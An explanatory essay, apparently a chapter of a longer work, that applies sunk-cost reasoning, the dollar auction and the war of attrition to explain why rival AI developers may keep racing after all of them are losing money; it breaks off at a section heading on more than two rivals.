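# Why Rivals in an AI Capability Race May Keep Investing After Both Have Lost

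## Sunk costs, exit, and what it means for both rivals to have lost

In an AI capability race, developers spend money to reach more powerful systems before their rivals do. Like a patent race or a price war, it can cost the competitors more than winning is worth, and they may continue even when they see this happening. In the dollar auction, economists' standard toy model of this problem, two bidders compete for a dollar bill and can each end up paying more than a dollar.

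The question arises for AI developers because some of their leaders say they would slow down if everyone else did. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, report that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both favoured a pause on that condition, and that Amodei thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

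Suppose two developers have each spent 80 units on a prize worth 100, and another year of racing would cost each of them 10 more. Should they spend it?

The 80 is a sunk cost, meaning spending that a firm cannot recover whatever it does next. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Costs That Do Not Matter for Decision Making* explains the idea with a restaurant. If the owner closes, another restaurant will pay a decent price for the ovens, so most of their cost is not sunk, but booths built to look like the inside of a spaceship will sell for almost nothing. The 10, written c per year, is an avoidable cost, meaning one that stops if the firm leaves the race. Some future costs are already sunk. A restaurant that has signed a long lease and cannot sublet will owe next year's rent whether or not it stays open. Similarly, a developer's bills for next year are avoidable only if leaving the race would cancel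 them.

The prize, written v, is the difference between what the winner gets and what the loser gets. If the winner's position is worth 130 and the loser's is worth 30, the prize is 100. The loser's position can still be worth something because exiting a capability race means giving up the attempt to advance the frontier, and a firm that does this can keep selling what it has already built. Competition economists usually use "exit" to mean a more complete withdrawal. In the OECD's *Les barrières à la sortie* (2019), a firm leaves a market when it stops making a product altogether or stops selling it in some region.

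A firm may also suffer a loss only because it leaves, such as a contract penalty, a forced sale of assets or lost standing. This loss is the exit cost, written X. The OECD note quotes the economist Richard Gilbert's definition of exit barriers, which also includes the profits a firm forgoes by leaving. X excludes those profits because they are already counted in the prize. X is set to zero for now.

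### Three ways for both to have lost

Somebody who looks at the two developers and concludes that both have lost may mean any of the following:

- Combined overspending: together the firms have spent more than the prize is worth.
- Individual loss: each firm, even the winner, ends up worse off than if it had never entered.
- Joint loss from going on: carrying on makes both firms worse off from now on than stopping together would.

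The two developers have together spent 160 on a prize of 100, and as a pair they have been unable to come out ahead since each passed 50. Yet if one spends another 10 and wins, it will have paid 90 for something worth 100, which is a profit. Such combined overspending doesn't require a mistake by either developer. *The Incidence of Overdissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1999) analyses contests in which everyone pays and the highest spender wins for certain. In equilibrium, where no player gains by changing only its own strategy, total spending does not exceed the prize on average. But the players randomise how much they spend, and with two players the total exceeds the prize in half of all plays. It is therefore useful to distinguish, as the paper does, the group's spending from one player's, and expected spending from actual spending.

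After three more years at 10 a year, each developer will have spent 110 on a prize worth 100, so each will have lost individually. The winner will be down 10 and the loser 110, and both would have done better to stay out.

By contrast, the claim that both developers will lose by going on concerns only the future, so past spending can't show whether it is true. That depends on what happens to the prize if both stop. Suppose one more year will settle the race. If both developers spend the 10, each has an even chance of winning, and if only one spends it, that one wins. The table gives a developer's expected payoff from now on, after subtracting the 10 if it goes on, under three assumptions about stopping and its alternatives.

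| Assumption | Both go on | It goes on, rival leaves | It leaves, rival goes on | Both stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If both stop, nobody gets the prize | 40 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| If both stop, they split the prize | 40 | 90 | 0 | 50 |
| They split it, and any further racing costs each an expected 45 in shared harm | −5 | 45 | −45 | 50 |

Neither the 80 nor the 110 appears anywhere in it.

If nobody gets the prize unless somebody finishes, continuing is a developer's best reply whatever its rival does. It yields 40 if the rival also continues and 90 if the rival stops, while stopping yields 0. Both continuing is therefore an equilibrium, and it leaves both better off than if both stopped. If each has already spent 110, combined overspending and individual loss both hold. Each developer then expects to end up 70 down if both continue (110 plus 10, less an even chance of 100) and 110 down if both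 stop, so stopping would be a mistake. A single owner of both firms would shut one to save 10, but would certainly finish with the other.

If the two developers would split the prize by stopping now, both lose by going on. Another year costs them 20 between them and doesn't change their odds of winning, so each can expect 40 instead of 50. This gives them a joint reason to stop now, which neither combined overspending nor individual loss does. But a developer that stops alone gets 0 instead of 40, and one that goes on when its rival stops gets 90 instead of 50. Going on is therefore each developer's best choice whatever the other does, and the only equilibrium is for both to go on. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs would be the same if neither developer had spent anything yet, so a race can be a joint loss from its first day.

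In the last line of the table, both firms face an added danger if either keeps developing. If its rival continues, a firm still does better by continuing (−5) than by stopping (−45), but if its rival stops, it now does better by stopping (50) than by continuing (45). Each firm therefore wants to stop if and only if the other does, which gives two equilibria, one in which both race and one in which both stop. Fudenberg and Koh read the remarks by Hassabis and Amodei as describing roughly this position. That may be right, but the remarks alone aren't enough to show it, because a firm in the prisoner's dilemma would also sincerely prefer a pause by everyone, even though it would then do better by breaking it.

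### The forward-looking rule

All of these comparisons apply one rule. A firm should continue if the expected gain from the next round exceeds the round's avoidable cost, counting as a gain any exit cost that it saves by staying. Let p be the amount by which the next round raises the firm's chance of winning. Then the firm continues if

pv + (the part of X that staying saves) > c.

With a prize of 100, a cost of 10 and no exit cost, the round is worth paying for if it adds more than 10 percentage points to the firm's chance of winning. If it adds only 5, the expected gain is 5 and the firm should leave. Now suppose that leaving would trigger a contract penalty of 8, which lapses if the firm completes the final round. Staying is then worth 13 against a cost of 10, so the firm should stay, even though it will probably lose. But if staying would only delay its exit by a year, the firm would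 still owe the 8 and would save just a year's interest on it, which is less than 1 at any ordinary rate and too little to justify staying.

Past spending does not affect the choice between staying and leaving, because it is the same either way. Let S be the sum already spent, and consider a final round in which staying saves the whole exit cost, X. Over the whole race, the firm's expected payoff is pv − c − S if it stays and −X − S if it leaves. S cancels when one is subtracted from the other, leaving a difference of pv + X − c. Teaching slides from NYU Stern give the general rule that the costs that matter in choosing between two options are the ones that differ between them.

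The right decision can be counterintuitive in two ways: finishing a project that will lose money, or abandoning one that has already taken a large investment. Macmillan illustrates the first with the film *Waterworld*. Late in filming, Universal had spent $140 million, needed $35 million more to finish, and expected $150 million in revenue. The film would lose about $25 million, but finishing it was still $115 million better than halting. In the same chapter, a company has put $300 million into a half-built factory and needs another $50 million to complete it, but could build an equally good factory of a new design from scratch for $40 million in the same time. It should abandon the first factory despite the $300 million already spent. Had Universal's producers foreseen everything at the outset, they could have stopped for a loss of $16 million. This suggests that individual loss is a strong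 reason not to enter, but one that comes too late for anyone who already has.

Universal's revenue did not depend on another studio giving up, though, whereas in a race p depends on the rival. Suppose a year of racing costs a developer 10 and buys only the chance that the rival quits. If the developer puts that chance above 10 percent, it should pay. If nothing has changed a year later except that another 10 is sunk, it should pay again. This rule ignores sunk costs, so the answer is the same whether the developer has already spent 80, 110 or 500. Two developers can both follow it correctly, without committing the sunk cost fallacy, and still each end up with a large loss.

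### How past spending comes back in

The sum S cancels, but having spent it may have changed the other terms in the rule, or the people who apply it.

Past spending most commonly affects the decision to continue by lowering the avoidable cost of doing so. A developer that has already built its data centre may face a bill of 10 where a newcomer would face 90. *The Sunk Cost "Fallacy" Is Not a Fallacy* (Doody, 2020) gives a definition that separates this from the error known as the sunk cost fallacy. A person honours sunk costs by choosing one option when, all else equal, they would have chosen the other had the costs not been sunk. Someone who uses a $100 opera ticket but would not have paid $1,000 at the door does not meet this definition, because the ticket only made the evening cheaper.

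Arkes and Blumer (1985) quote a nuclear industry executive who planned to get "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground" before protesters could organise, after which nobody sane would stop the plant. They call this reasoning irrational, and it is if the argument is that the money already spent must not go to waste. But a nearly complete plant also costs little to finish, and on that reading the executive understood the forward-looking rule. There is some evidence of the same effect across industries. *Sunk Costs and Concentration in Homogeneous Product Industries*, which covers 31 chemical products, found more producers where sunk costs were high relative to variable costs, after allowing for market size and the cost of entry. Such plants cost little to keep running, so their owners have less to gain by closing them.

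Past spending can also raise the cost of leaving. A firm that invests heavily signs long contracts, hires people and takes on other obligations, some of which fall due only if it stops. The OECD's *Summary of Discussion of the roundtable on Barriers to Exit* (2020) lists the costs of ending contracts early, cleaning up sites and paying off staff. It also includes the economist Mary Deily's account of the big American steelmakers, whose closure was long delayed by exit costs and, to a lesser extent, by managers who were slow to see that demand would not return. A firm loses a sunk cost whether it stays or goes, so sunk costs are not strictly an exit barrier, although the OECD document calls them the most common one. The firm stays because leaving is expensive or because carrying on costs little.

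Finally, past spending changes how decision-makers think and how others judge them. Psychologists use the term escalation of commitment for putting more resources into a failing course of action because of what one has already put in. One reason is attachment. Harrigan (2013), in *Overcoming Exit Barriers*, mentions a small appliance firm that could not drop a waffle-baker nobody was buying until its chief executive retired. Another is bookkeeping, because specialised equipment may have lost its value years ago, but the loss appears in the accounts only when the firm disposes of it. Continuing may also be sensible in some cases. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, argue that reacting to sunk costs is often rational, because they carry information, because reputation is at stake, or because money and time are short. Doody thinks it reasonable for social creatures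 to want a record in which others will not find a blunder.

If investors or recruits think less of the firm for giving up, the loss belongs in X as the reputational stake, the part of the exit cost that comes from being seen to give up. If the bad impression harms only the executive, the firm and the executive face different payoffs. A round that costs 10 and returns 5 is bad for the firm, but an executive who expects to lose their job when the firm pulls out doesn't pay the 10.

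## The dollar auction: bidding past the value of the prize

The dollar auction puts two bidders in much the same position as the two developers, who had to decide each year whether to pay 10 more for a chance at 100. In *The Dollar Auction game*, Shubik (1971) described a parlour game in which an auctioneer takes bids in steps of five cents and sells a dollar bill to the highest bidder. The second-highest bidder also has to pay their own bid. If the bidding stops with Alice at 10 cents and Bob at 25, Bob gets the dollar for 25 cents, while Alice pays 10 cents and gets nothing.

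Suppose Alice opens with 5 cents and Bob answers with 10. Alice can quit and lose 5 cents, or bid 15 and gain 85 if Bob quits, so she bids. Bob can then quit and lose 10 cents, or bid 20 and gain 80 if Alice quits, so he bids too. The table shows the trailing bidder's choice as the bids rise, with all amounts in cents.

| Trailing bid | Leading bid | Result of quitting | Result of raising, if the rival then quits | Difference |
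|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | −5 | +85 (bid of 15) | 90 |
| 45 | 50 | −45 | +45 (bid of 55) | 90 |
| 90 | 95 | −90 | 0 (bid of 100) | 90 |
| 95 | 100 | −95 | −5 (bid of 105) | 90 |
| 295 | 300 | −295 | −205 (bid of 305) | 90 |

The trailing bidder always adds 10 cents to raise, 5 to match the rival's bid and 5 to exceed it, and wins 100 cents if the rival then gives up. By the forward-looking rule, raising is worth it whenever the chance of the rival giving up is above 10 percent, however much the two have already bid.

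When the bids stand at 50 and 55 cents, the two bidders have together offered $1.05 for a dollar, and the auctioneer is in profit. Once the high bid reaches $1.05, even the winner will lose money. But neither point gives the trailing bidder a new reason to stop. A bidder who has offered 95 cents against a rival's dollar can stop and lose the 95 cents, or bid $1.05 and perhaps lose only 5 cents. Resolving in advance to stop at 50 cents doesn't help much either. *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction* (Ødegaard and Zheng, 2017) points out that bidders who reach their chosen limit may change their minds, because one more small raise would still put them in front.

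After the first bid, continuing makes the bidders worse off as a group, as it did the developers who could have stopped and split the prize. Someone will already get the dollar, so each further raise only moves 10 cents from the bidders to the auctioneer.

Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) quotes Shubik's advice to hold the auction at a party, when spirits are high and nobody starts calculating until at least two bids are in. Shubik reported that total payments of three to five dollars were not uncommon. The same post mentions the economist John Kay, who saw the bailouts of banks and of Greece as a dollar auction because governments kept thinking that one more payment would be enough.

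### Equal budgets that both bidders know

For fifteen years nobody had a solution to the game. In *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction*, O'Neill (1986) solved it for two players who each have a fixed amount of money. The players can't collude or make threats, they can raise the bid by any multiple of five cents, and a player who is indifferent between bidding and not bidding does not bid. If both have $2.50, the first bidder should open at 60 cents and the other should not bid.

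The argument uses backward induction, working from the last possible move to the first. A bid of $2.50 wins because nobody can top it. A bidder will add 95 cents to their own bid if that is certain to win the dollar, but won't add a whole dollar. So if Alice has bid $1.55, she will answer any higher bid below $2.50 by raising hers to $2.50. Bob can beat her only by bidding $2.50 himself, which he won't do because he has bid at most $1.50 and would have to add at least a dollar. A bid of $1.55 therefore also wins.

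The same reasoning applies to a bid of 60 cents, which is 95 cents lower. If Alice has bid 60 cents, she will answer any higher bid short of $1.55 by jumping to $1.55. Bob, who has bid nothing, would have to pay $1.55 for the dollar to stop her, so he stays out and she gets it for 60 cents. If she opened any lower, Bob would bid 60 cents himself and win.

With the budget b and the prize s both counted in nickels, the right opening bid is

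((b − 1) mod (s − 1)) + 1,

where "mod" gives the remainder after division. (This is the special case, for players who care only about their own profit, of a formula by Waniek, Tran-Thanh and colleagues, in *The Dollar Auction with Spiteful Players*.) A dollar is 20 nickels and $2.50 is 50, so we divide 49 by 19, which leaves 11, and add 1 to get 12 nickels, or 60 cents. If both players have $2.55 the answer is 65 cents. At $2.85 it has risen to 95 cents, and at $2.90 it drops to 5.

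So one more nickel in each purse can lower the price of the dollar from 95 cents to 5, which makes the solution very fragile. Suppose Alice has $2.90, Bob has $2.85, and each assumes the other has the same amount, so each is wrong by a nickel. Alice opens at 5 cents, which she calculates will end the auction. Bob calculates that 95 cents will win, so he bids that. Following the same calculations, Alice bids $1.00, Bob $1.90, Alice $1.95, Bob $2.85, and Alice $2.90, which Bob can't beat. Together they pay $5.75 for the dollar, although each raise cost the player making it at most 95 cents and, on that player's assumption, was sure to win.

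Less stubborn bidders would revise their guesses after the first surprise, but the formula would then be of little use to them. It is even less useful to a firm that can raise money during the contest. An AI developer that can go back to its investors has no highest possible bid to work backward from, and its rival can't tell how much the investors will put in.

Later work also found that escalation returns when the assumptions change. Demange (1992) proved in *Rational Escalation* that if the players are somewhat uncertain about each other's strength, the only stable equilibrium may involve escalation. Wolfgang Leininger had found in 1989 that escalation can also occur in equilibrium when players may randomise. He also studied a version without a minimum raise, in which the players can keep outbidding each other with ever smaller raises while the bids approach a limit. If the raises are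 8 cents, then 4, then 2 and so on, they never add up to more than 16 cents. Neither player quits or wins, so the escalation ends in a draw.

### Bidding without a budget limit

Ødegaard and Zheng restore the original rules, with no budget, a fixed increment, and a prize whose value everyone knows. Let v be the value of the prize and δ the increment. The trailing bidder has to pay 2δ to take the lead. In an equilibrium they describe for two active bidders, the trailing bidder raises with the same probability, y, at every turn.

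This probability must lie strictly between 0 and 1. If the trailing bidder were certain to quit, the lead would be worth the whole prize, so raising would be profitable. If the trailing bidder were certain to raise, the leader would never collect the prize, so nobody would pay for the lead. The trailing bidder must therefore be indifferent between quitting and raising. Quitting is worth 0 from now on, so raising must also be worth 0, which means the lead is worth exactly the 2δ it costs.

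The leader gets v if the trailing bidder quits, which happens with probability 1 − y. Otherwise the leader becomes the trailing bidder, a position worth 0. This gives

(1 − y)v = 2δ, and therefore y = 1 − 2δ/v.

With a dollar prize and bids rising in nickels, y is 0.9, so the rival has a 10 percent chance of quitting each time. At that chance, a raise breaks even on average. The bids already made don't appear in the formula, so the auction is as likely to continue at three dollars as at 30 cents.

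If the bids start at 5 and 10 cents, the chance of reaching a later stage is 0.9^n, where n is the number of raises needed to get there.

| Stage | Bids at that stage | Further raises | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined bids pass $1 | 50 and 55 cents | 9 | 39% |
| Top bid passes $1 | $1.00 and $1.05 | 19 | 14% |
| Combined bids pass $3 | $1.50 and $1.55 | 29 | 5% |
| Combined bids pass $5 | $2.50 and $2.55 | 49 | 0.6% |

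In about two of every five auctions where bidding reaches 10 cents, the two bidders together pay more than a dollar. In about one in seven, both lose money, even though neither has made a mistake at any point.

But equilibrium bidders do not overpay on average. Anyone can guarantee a payoff of 0 by never bidding, so in equilibrium nobody has a negative expected payoff at the start. The bidders' combined payoff is the value of the prize minus their payments, so their expected payments can't exceed that value. Shubik had conjectured that they would.

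The arithmetic supports this, although one figure looks like an exception. After bids of 5 and 10 cents, there will be nine more raises on average, at 10 cents each. Adding the 15 cents already bid brings expected payments to $1.05. But that average covers only auctions that receive a second bid. In the most costly two-player equilibrium, the second player answers the opening 5-cent bid 95 percent of the time. The auctioneer therefore collects 5 cents in one auction out of twenty and an average of $1.05 in the other nineteen, for an overall average of exactly $1. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries found the same pattern in their contests.

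At the other extreme is an equilibrium in which the first player bids a nickel and nobody answers. Answering would start a bidding war in which the lead is worth only the 10 cents it costs, so the second player loses nothing by staying out. A continuum of equilibria lies between these two, one for each probability that someone answers the first bid. Ødegaard and Zheng (2019), in *Surplus dissipating equilibria in the dollar auction*, suggest that the overbidding seen in experiments may be a coordination failure among players with all these equilibria to choose from.

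The fixed increment matters because it rules out a large opening bid. If Alice could open at 95 cents, Bob would have to pay at least a dollar to top her. She would make only a nickel, but there would be no bidding war. The model therefore suits contests in which a competitor can get slightly ahead but can't take a lead large enough to end the contest.

### A third bidder

In a two-bidder auction, a bidder who declines to raise loses, but with three bidders, one can sit out a turn while the other two spend, then rejoin later. One of Ødegaard and Zheng's examples is the Netflix Prize, a contest launched in 2006 that offered a million dollars for a better film-recommendation algorithm. Contestants could see one another's scores and overtake the leader at any time, and Netflix kept the rights to every submission.

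*Trilateral escalation in the dollar auction* (Ødegaard and Zheng, 2022) works out what three such bidders might do. In its version, all three pay their own highest bids. If two try to raise at once, one is chosen at random and only that bidder's raise counts. Suppose Alice has bid 10 cents, Bob 5 and Carol nothing.

Bob and Carol both try to bid 15. If Carol gets the bid by chance, the order becomes Carol, Alice, Bob, with the same gaps as before, and the situation repeats. If Bob gets it, he is at 15, Alice is at 10 and Carol is still at 0. Alice could then take the lead by raising her bid 10 cents, but surprisingly she pauses and leaves Carol either to jump to 20 or to let Bob win.

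Alice pauses because she would gain nothing by taking the lead. Carol would then be 20 cents behind and would give up for good, leaving Alice and Bob in the two-bidder fight, where the lead is worth exactly what Alice would have paid for it. If Carol jumps instead, the three are close together again at 20, 15 and 10 cents, and Alice's position is worth something even though she is last. Pausing makes Carol's jump more likely to succeed.

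With a one-dollar prize and bids in nickels, the equations value a lead at 20 cents when the three bidders are bunched together. Carol would have to pay 20 cents to jump from 0 to 20, so she is indifferent, and she jumps about 22 percent of the time. Otherwise Bob takes the dollar for 15 cents. When the bids are 10, 5 and 0 cents, the three positions are worth about 20, 39 and 2.5 cents from then on. Second place is worth more than first because its holder may be about to make the raise that leaves Carol too far behind. Together, the positions are worth about 62 cents, compared with 10 cents if Carol had dropped out and left the other two to fight. Expected payments over the whole auction are about 53 cents, compared with $1.05 in the two-bidder fight.

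So an extra rival can make escalation milder. This equilibrium exists only if the prize is more than 17.5 times the bid increment. For a one-dollar prize, a nickel increment is small enough, but a dime is not. *Dynamic Escalation in Multiplayer Rivalries* (Ødegaard and Zheng, 2018) concludes that firms struggling to survive in a market may find it easier to collude if there are more than two of them. That conclusion seems a bit hasty, because the two-bidder fight is still an equilibrium when a third bidder is present, and nothing in the rules leads the three to the better one. For example, Alice has no reason to pause if she doesn't trust Carol to jump.

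### Whether escalation needs irrational bidders

O'Neill concluded that rational players would not bid against each other, so the dollar auction is not a trap in the way that a prisoner's dilemma is, and it works by exploiting some irrationality in the bidders. His conclusion follows if the bidders have equal budgets and know it. Without that assumption, two rational people can end up paying $1.05 and $1.00 for a dollar, as in the equilibria above, so a single costly auction is not evidence that anybody was irrational.

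If an auctioneer regularly made money from the game, the bidders could not all be playing an equilibrium of the kind described, because none allows payments to exceed the prize on average. Shubik's accounts of the game at parties seem to fit this pattern. He called total payments of three to five dollars "not uncommon", but in the two-bidder equilibrium they pass three dollars in only about one auction in twenty. He also thought that the game usually ended in disaster for both bidders, while the equilibrium puts the chance at roughly one in seven. These accounts are anecdotes, though, and not everyone bids so wildly. In a live version with 1,395 people, reported in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation* (Ferraz and Houf, 2026), the median pair's average price was half the prize.

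The computer scientist Pierre Lescanne goes much further in defending the bidders, arguing in *Rationality and Escalation in Infinite Extensive Games* (2011) that they could be rational even if they kept bidding for ever. He starts from the claim that "both always quit" is not an equilibrium when the bidding has no limit, because if Bob is going to quit at his next turn, Alice should raise once and take the dollar. Lescanne was at first convinced of the opposite, and changed his mind only after failing to prove it in Coq, a program that checks proofs.

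However, there is an equilibrium in which Alice raises at every turn and Bob quits at every turn. It is subgame-perfect, which means that it remains an equilibrium from any point the bidding could reach. Raising against someone who never quits wastes 10 cents, and raising against someone who always quits wins a dollar for 10 cents, so neither bidder wants to change. Reversing the roles gives a second equilibrium. If Alice follows the first and Bob the second, both raise every time and the auction never ends, even though each is playing a strategy that belongs to an equilibrium.

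The problem is that each player wrongly expects the other to stop, at every turn. Both players raising forever is not an equilibrium under Lescanne's own definitions. After Bob has raised forty times, Alice needs some reason to think he won't raise again, and Lescanne doesn't give her one. Lescanne has shown that a player can defend each raise on its own, which is weaker than showing that it is rational to keep raising forever.

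His criticism of O'Neill seems stronger. O'Neill's solution comes from a game with a last possible bid, and a result that holds for every such game may not hold for a game without one. Shubik had deliberately left out any upper limit because he thought it would add nothing of general interest. *Intelligent Escalation and the Principle of Relativity* (Lescanne, 2014) contrasts this choice with a textbook by Martin Osborne, which calls escalation inconsistent with equilibrium but assumes that each player has a fixed amount of money. Two bidders who know that their money must run out somewhere, but have no idea where, can't do the backward induction either. Their position is probably closer to the unlimited game than to O'Neill's.

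The bidders may also want something other than the dollar. Waniek, Tran-Thanh and colleagues study bidders who gain from each other's losses. A bidder with spite α maximises

(1 − α) × own profit − α × the rival's profit.

A bidder with α = 0 is ordinary, and one with α = 1 is malicious and cares only about hurting the rival. Spite raises how much a bidder will add to their bid to win, because winning also takes the dollar away from the rival. An ordinary bidder will add up to 95 cents, and one with α = ¼ will add up to $1.30.

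If both players have a spite of at least one half, each tops the other by a nickel until one of them is a dollar short of the budget, and then the other bids everything. With $2.50 each, they finish at $2.50 and $1.50 and pay four dollars in total, which is in the middle of Shubik's range. But if both have a spite below one half and both know this, the auction usually ends after a single bid, as it does for O'Neill's players.

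Spite can do more damage when one side doesn't expect it. *Spiteful Bidding in the Dollar Auction* (Waniek, Nieścieruk and colleagues, 2015) matches a spiteful bidder against an unsuspecting opponent who plays O'Neill's strategy. With equal budgets, a strongly spiteful bidder can almost always make the opponent spend most of their money and still take the prize. A malicious bidder with the larger budget can make the opponent pay nearly the full value of the prize without getting it. A malicious bidder with the smaller budget can do even more harm, drawing the opponent into spending more than the malicious bidder's entire budget. Waniek and colleagues suggest that this happens because a weak opponent looks easy to beat.

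"Spite" may be the wrong word when a bidder has a strategic reason to hurt its rival. Waniek, Tran-Thanh and colleagues give the examples of Reagan's acceleration of the arms race, which they describe as a way to destabilise the Soviet economy, and Saudi Arabia's overproduction of oil to hurt its competitors. A firm can likewise want its rival to lose money for ordinary commercial reasons, since a weakened rival will be easier to compete with later. In the model, a firm with this motive, like a malicious one, will pay more than the prize is worth because its rival is paying too.

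## The war of attrition: how long rivals hold out

In the dollar auction, bidders take turns, and only the one who is behind has to decide whether to bid again. Two AI developers instead spend at the same time, and either can quit at any time. The standard model for this is the war of attrition, in which both rivals pay a running cost until one quits and the other takes the prize.

The model comes from biology, where Maynard Smith (1974) used it in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* to explain contests in which two animals display at each other without fighting and the one that continues longer wins. Both animals sacrifice the same amount, because the contest ends as soon as one gives way. The prize, like v, is only the difference between winning and losing, since a bird that loses a territory can usually still breed somewhere worse.

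### Deriving the concession rate

Suppose the two developers each pay 10 a year for a prize of 100, and leaving costs nothing. They can't both plan to quit on the same date, because either could then wait one more day and take the whole prize. In an equilibrium where both behave alike, each must therefore choose its quitting date at random.

Let h be the concession rate, the chance per unit of time that a firm still in the race gives up. A developer will randomise only if it is indifferent between leaving now and staying a little longer. Levin (2004), in *Wars of Attrition*, sets out the comparison for a short period dt. Staying costs c·dt and brings a chance h·dt that the rival quits, which is worth v. The two balance when

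vh·dt = c·dt, and therefore h = c/v.

With these numbers, each developer concedes at a rate of 10 percent a year. Under the forward-looking rule, that rate makes its rival indifferent between staying and leaving. If the developer conceded faster, the rival would always do better to stay, and if it conceded more slowly, the rival would do better to leave at once.

The race ends when either developer quits, which happens at a rate of 20 percent a year, so it lasts five years on average. Together the developers spend 20 a year, so on average they spend 100, the full value of the prize. Each wins half the time, so it expects 50 in winnings and 50 in costs, for a net gain of 0, the same as if it had quit on the first day.

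Many races run well past the average. The probability that this one lasts longer than t years is e^(−2ht). There is a 37 percent chance, e^(−1), that it lasts more than five years, when combined spending passes the prize, and a 14 percent chance, e^(−2), that it lasts more than ten, when each firm alone has spent more than the prize. The figures for the dollar auction were almost the same, 39 and 14 percent, because it is nearly the same game played in steps.

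The concession rate h doesn't depend on how long the race has lasted. If the race is still going after ten years, each developer has spent 100 and still concedes at a rate of 10 percent a year, so the race will last another five years on average, the same as when it began.

The concession rate, h, depends only on the ratio of the annual cost to the prize. If both double, h stays at 10 percent. If only the cost doubles, h rises to 20 percent and the race will probably end sooner. So a steep rise in developers' spending isn't enough to show that one of them will soon give up, because the prize may have grown too.

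Maynard Smith also asked whether a contestant should reveal how long it means to go on. If announcements aren't binding, everyone will say they will go on forever, so nobody will learn anything from them. An accurate announcement helps the opponent, who can wait out anyone about to leave. He therefore expected contestants to look equally determined until they stopped. An earlier study of Siamese fighting fish fit this prediction fairly well. Contests varied greatly in length, and the eventual loser behaved much like the winner until close to the end.

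### Equilibria in which one side leaves at once

The same game has other equilibria. As in the dollar auction, one side can plan never to quit while the other gives up at the first chance. If Alice plans never to quit, Bob leaves immediately and she takes the prize. Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, points out that Alice's threat to fight forever costs her nothing, because Bob never tests it.

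Almost any visible difference between the two could settle who plays Alice. Maynard Smith showed that a rule such as "the first to arrive stays" can be stable even if arriving first doesn't affect how long an animal could last. He cites an experiment with hamadryas baboons in which one male spent 15 minutes with a female while another male watched. When the second male was let in, he didn't challenge the first. The two males later swapped roles with a different female, and again the first to arrive kept her. AI developers have no such rule they all accept, and each can probably think of a difference that favours itself.

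When the rivals value the prize differently, the random equilibrium favors the one with less to gain. Suppose the prize is worth 50 to one developer and 100 to the other, and each pays 10 a year. Each developer's concession rate has to keep its rival indifferent between staying and quitting, so it depends on the rival's prize. The developer with more to gain concedes at a rate of 10/50, or 20 percent a year, and the one with less to gain at 10/100, or 10 percent. The developer with less to gain therefore wins two times out of three. Levin finds this strange and suggests that it may be more realistic for that developer to leave at once.

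### What private information changes

A developer usually knows its own costs and plans better than its rival's. Suppose the prize is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 200 to each developer, and only that developer knows the figure. Levin derives an equilibrium in which developers that value the prize more choose later quitting dates. With a cost of 10 a year, the dates are as follows.

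| Value of winning | Developer gives up after | Concession rate at that time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9 months | 20% a year |
| 100 | 3.9 years | 10% a year |
| 150 | 12.7 years | 6.7% a year |

Now the developer with more to gain always wins. The concession rate is still c/v, but v is the value to a developer about to quit, which rises as developers with less to gain drop out. Unlike in the basic game, a race that has lasted ten years therefore has longer left to run, on average, than a new one. Fudenberg and Tirole (1986), in *A Theory of Exit in Duopoly*, describe the same effect with privately known costs. The longer a rival survives, the more reason a firm has to suspect that the rival's costs are low.

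Private information alone doesn't get rid of the other equilibria. Nalebuff and Riley (1985), in *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*, found a continuum of them. Fudenberg and Tirole obtained a single equilibrium by assuming that each firm might have costs so low that it would stay for ever whatever its rival did. Threatening to stay for ever is then costly for an ordinary firm, because its rival might never leave.

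Levin's notes give a simple version, in which each side knows what the prize is worth to the other but there is a small chance, z, that either is a stubborn type that never quits. As time passes and a developer stays in, its rival becomes more convinced that it is stubborn. Once the rival is certain, it gives up unless it is stubborn too. In equilibrium both sides must reach this point at the same moment. But an ordinary strong developer quits faster than an ordinary weak one, as in the odd result above, so a strong developer that is still racing would be convincing sooner. The weaker one can catch up only by being quite likely to quit at the very start, which makes its staying more impressive. It does so with probability

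1 − z^(1 − r),

where r is the smaller value of the prize divided by the larger.

If the prize is worth 50 to the weaker developer and 100 to the stronger one, and the probability z that a rival is irrational is 1 percent, the weaker developer leaves at once 90 percent of the time. If z is one in ten thousand, this rises to 99 percent. So even a tiny doubt about the rival's rationality prevents most of the fighting.

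The weaker developer is much less likely to leave at once when the two values are close. If they are 95 and 100 and z is again 1 percent, it does so only 21 percent of the time. Raising that to 90 percent would require lowering z to one in a hundred billion billion. Reputation can matter more than a small difference in value. If both developers value the prize equally, but one has a 2 percent chance of being stubborn and the other 1 percent, the one that seems less likely to be stubborn gives up immediately half the time.

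Myatt (2025), in *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition*, combines private values with several such disturbances, including a chance that a player is unable to leave and a deadline in the distant future. As the disturbance shrinks, the player whom both sides perceive as weaker almost always leaves at once, even if it values the prize more. Perceived strength depends more on a player's chance of having a very high value than on its average value. In one example, a player with a lower average value counts as stronger because its value is more uncertain. Myatt reports more generally that uncertainty about a player tends to strengthen it. A developer could then benefit from keeping rivals uncertain about how much it wants to win.

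*The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information* (Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon, 2020) gives another argument against the random equilibrium. In its model, market conditions fluctuate and the firms get different payoffs from leaving. If the firms' strategies depend only on current conditions, no equilibrium has random quitting, however small the fluctuations and the difference in payoffs. In the equilibria that remain, one firm leaves when conditions get bad enough and the other outlasts it.

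Myatt concludes that the war of attrition can't by itself explain why real concessions take so long. That is a serious problem for explaining a long AI race by the 10 percent rule alone. But Myatt also finds that exit is instant only if the disturbance is very small, and that players who look nearly equal do fight. These selection arguments also assume that both firms agree on who looks weaker. If each developer believes that it is stronger and that its rival knows this, both may wait for a concession that neither intends to make. Agastya and McAfee (2006), in *Continuing Wars of Attrition*, offer a different explanation, in which a player must win a series of battles to win the war. Their model has one kind of equilibrium in which the two sides fight to the finish and another in which they stop fighting.

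### More than two rivals

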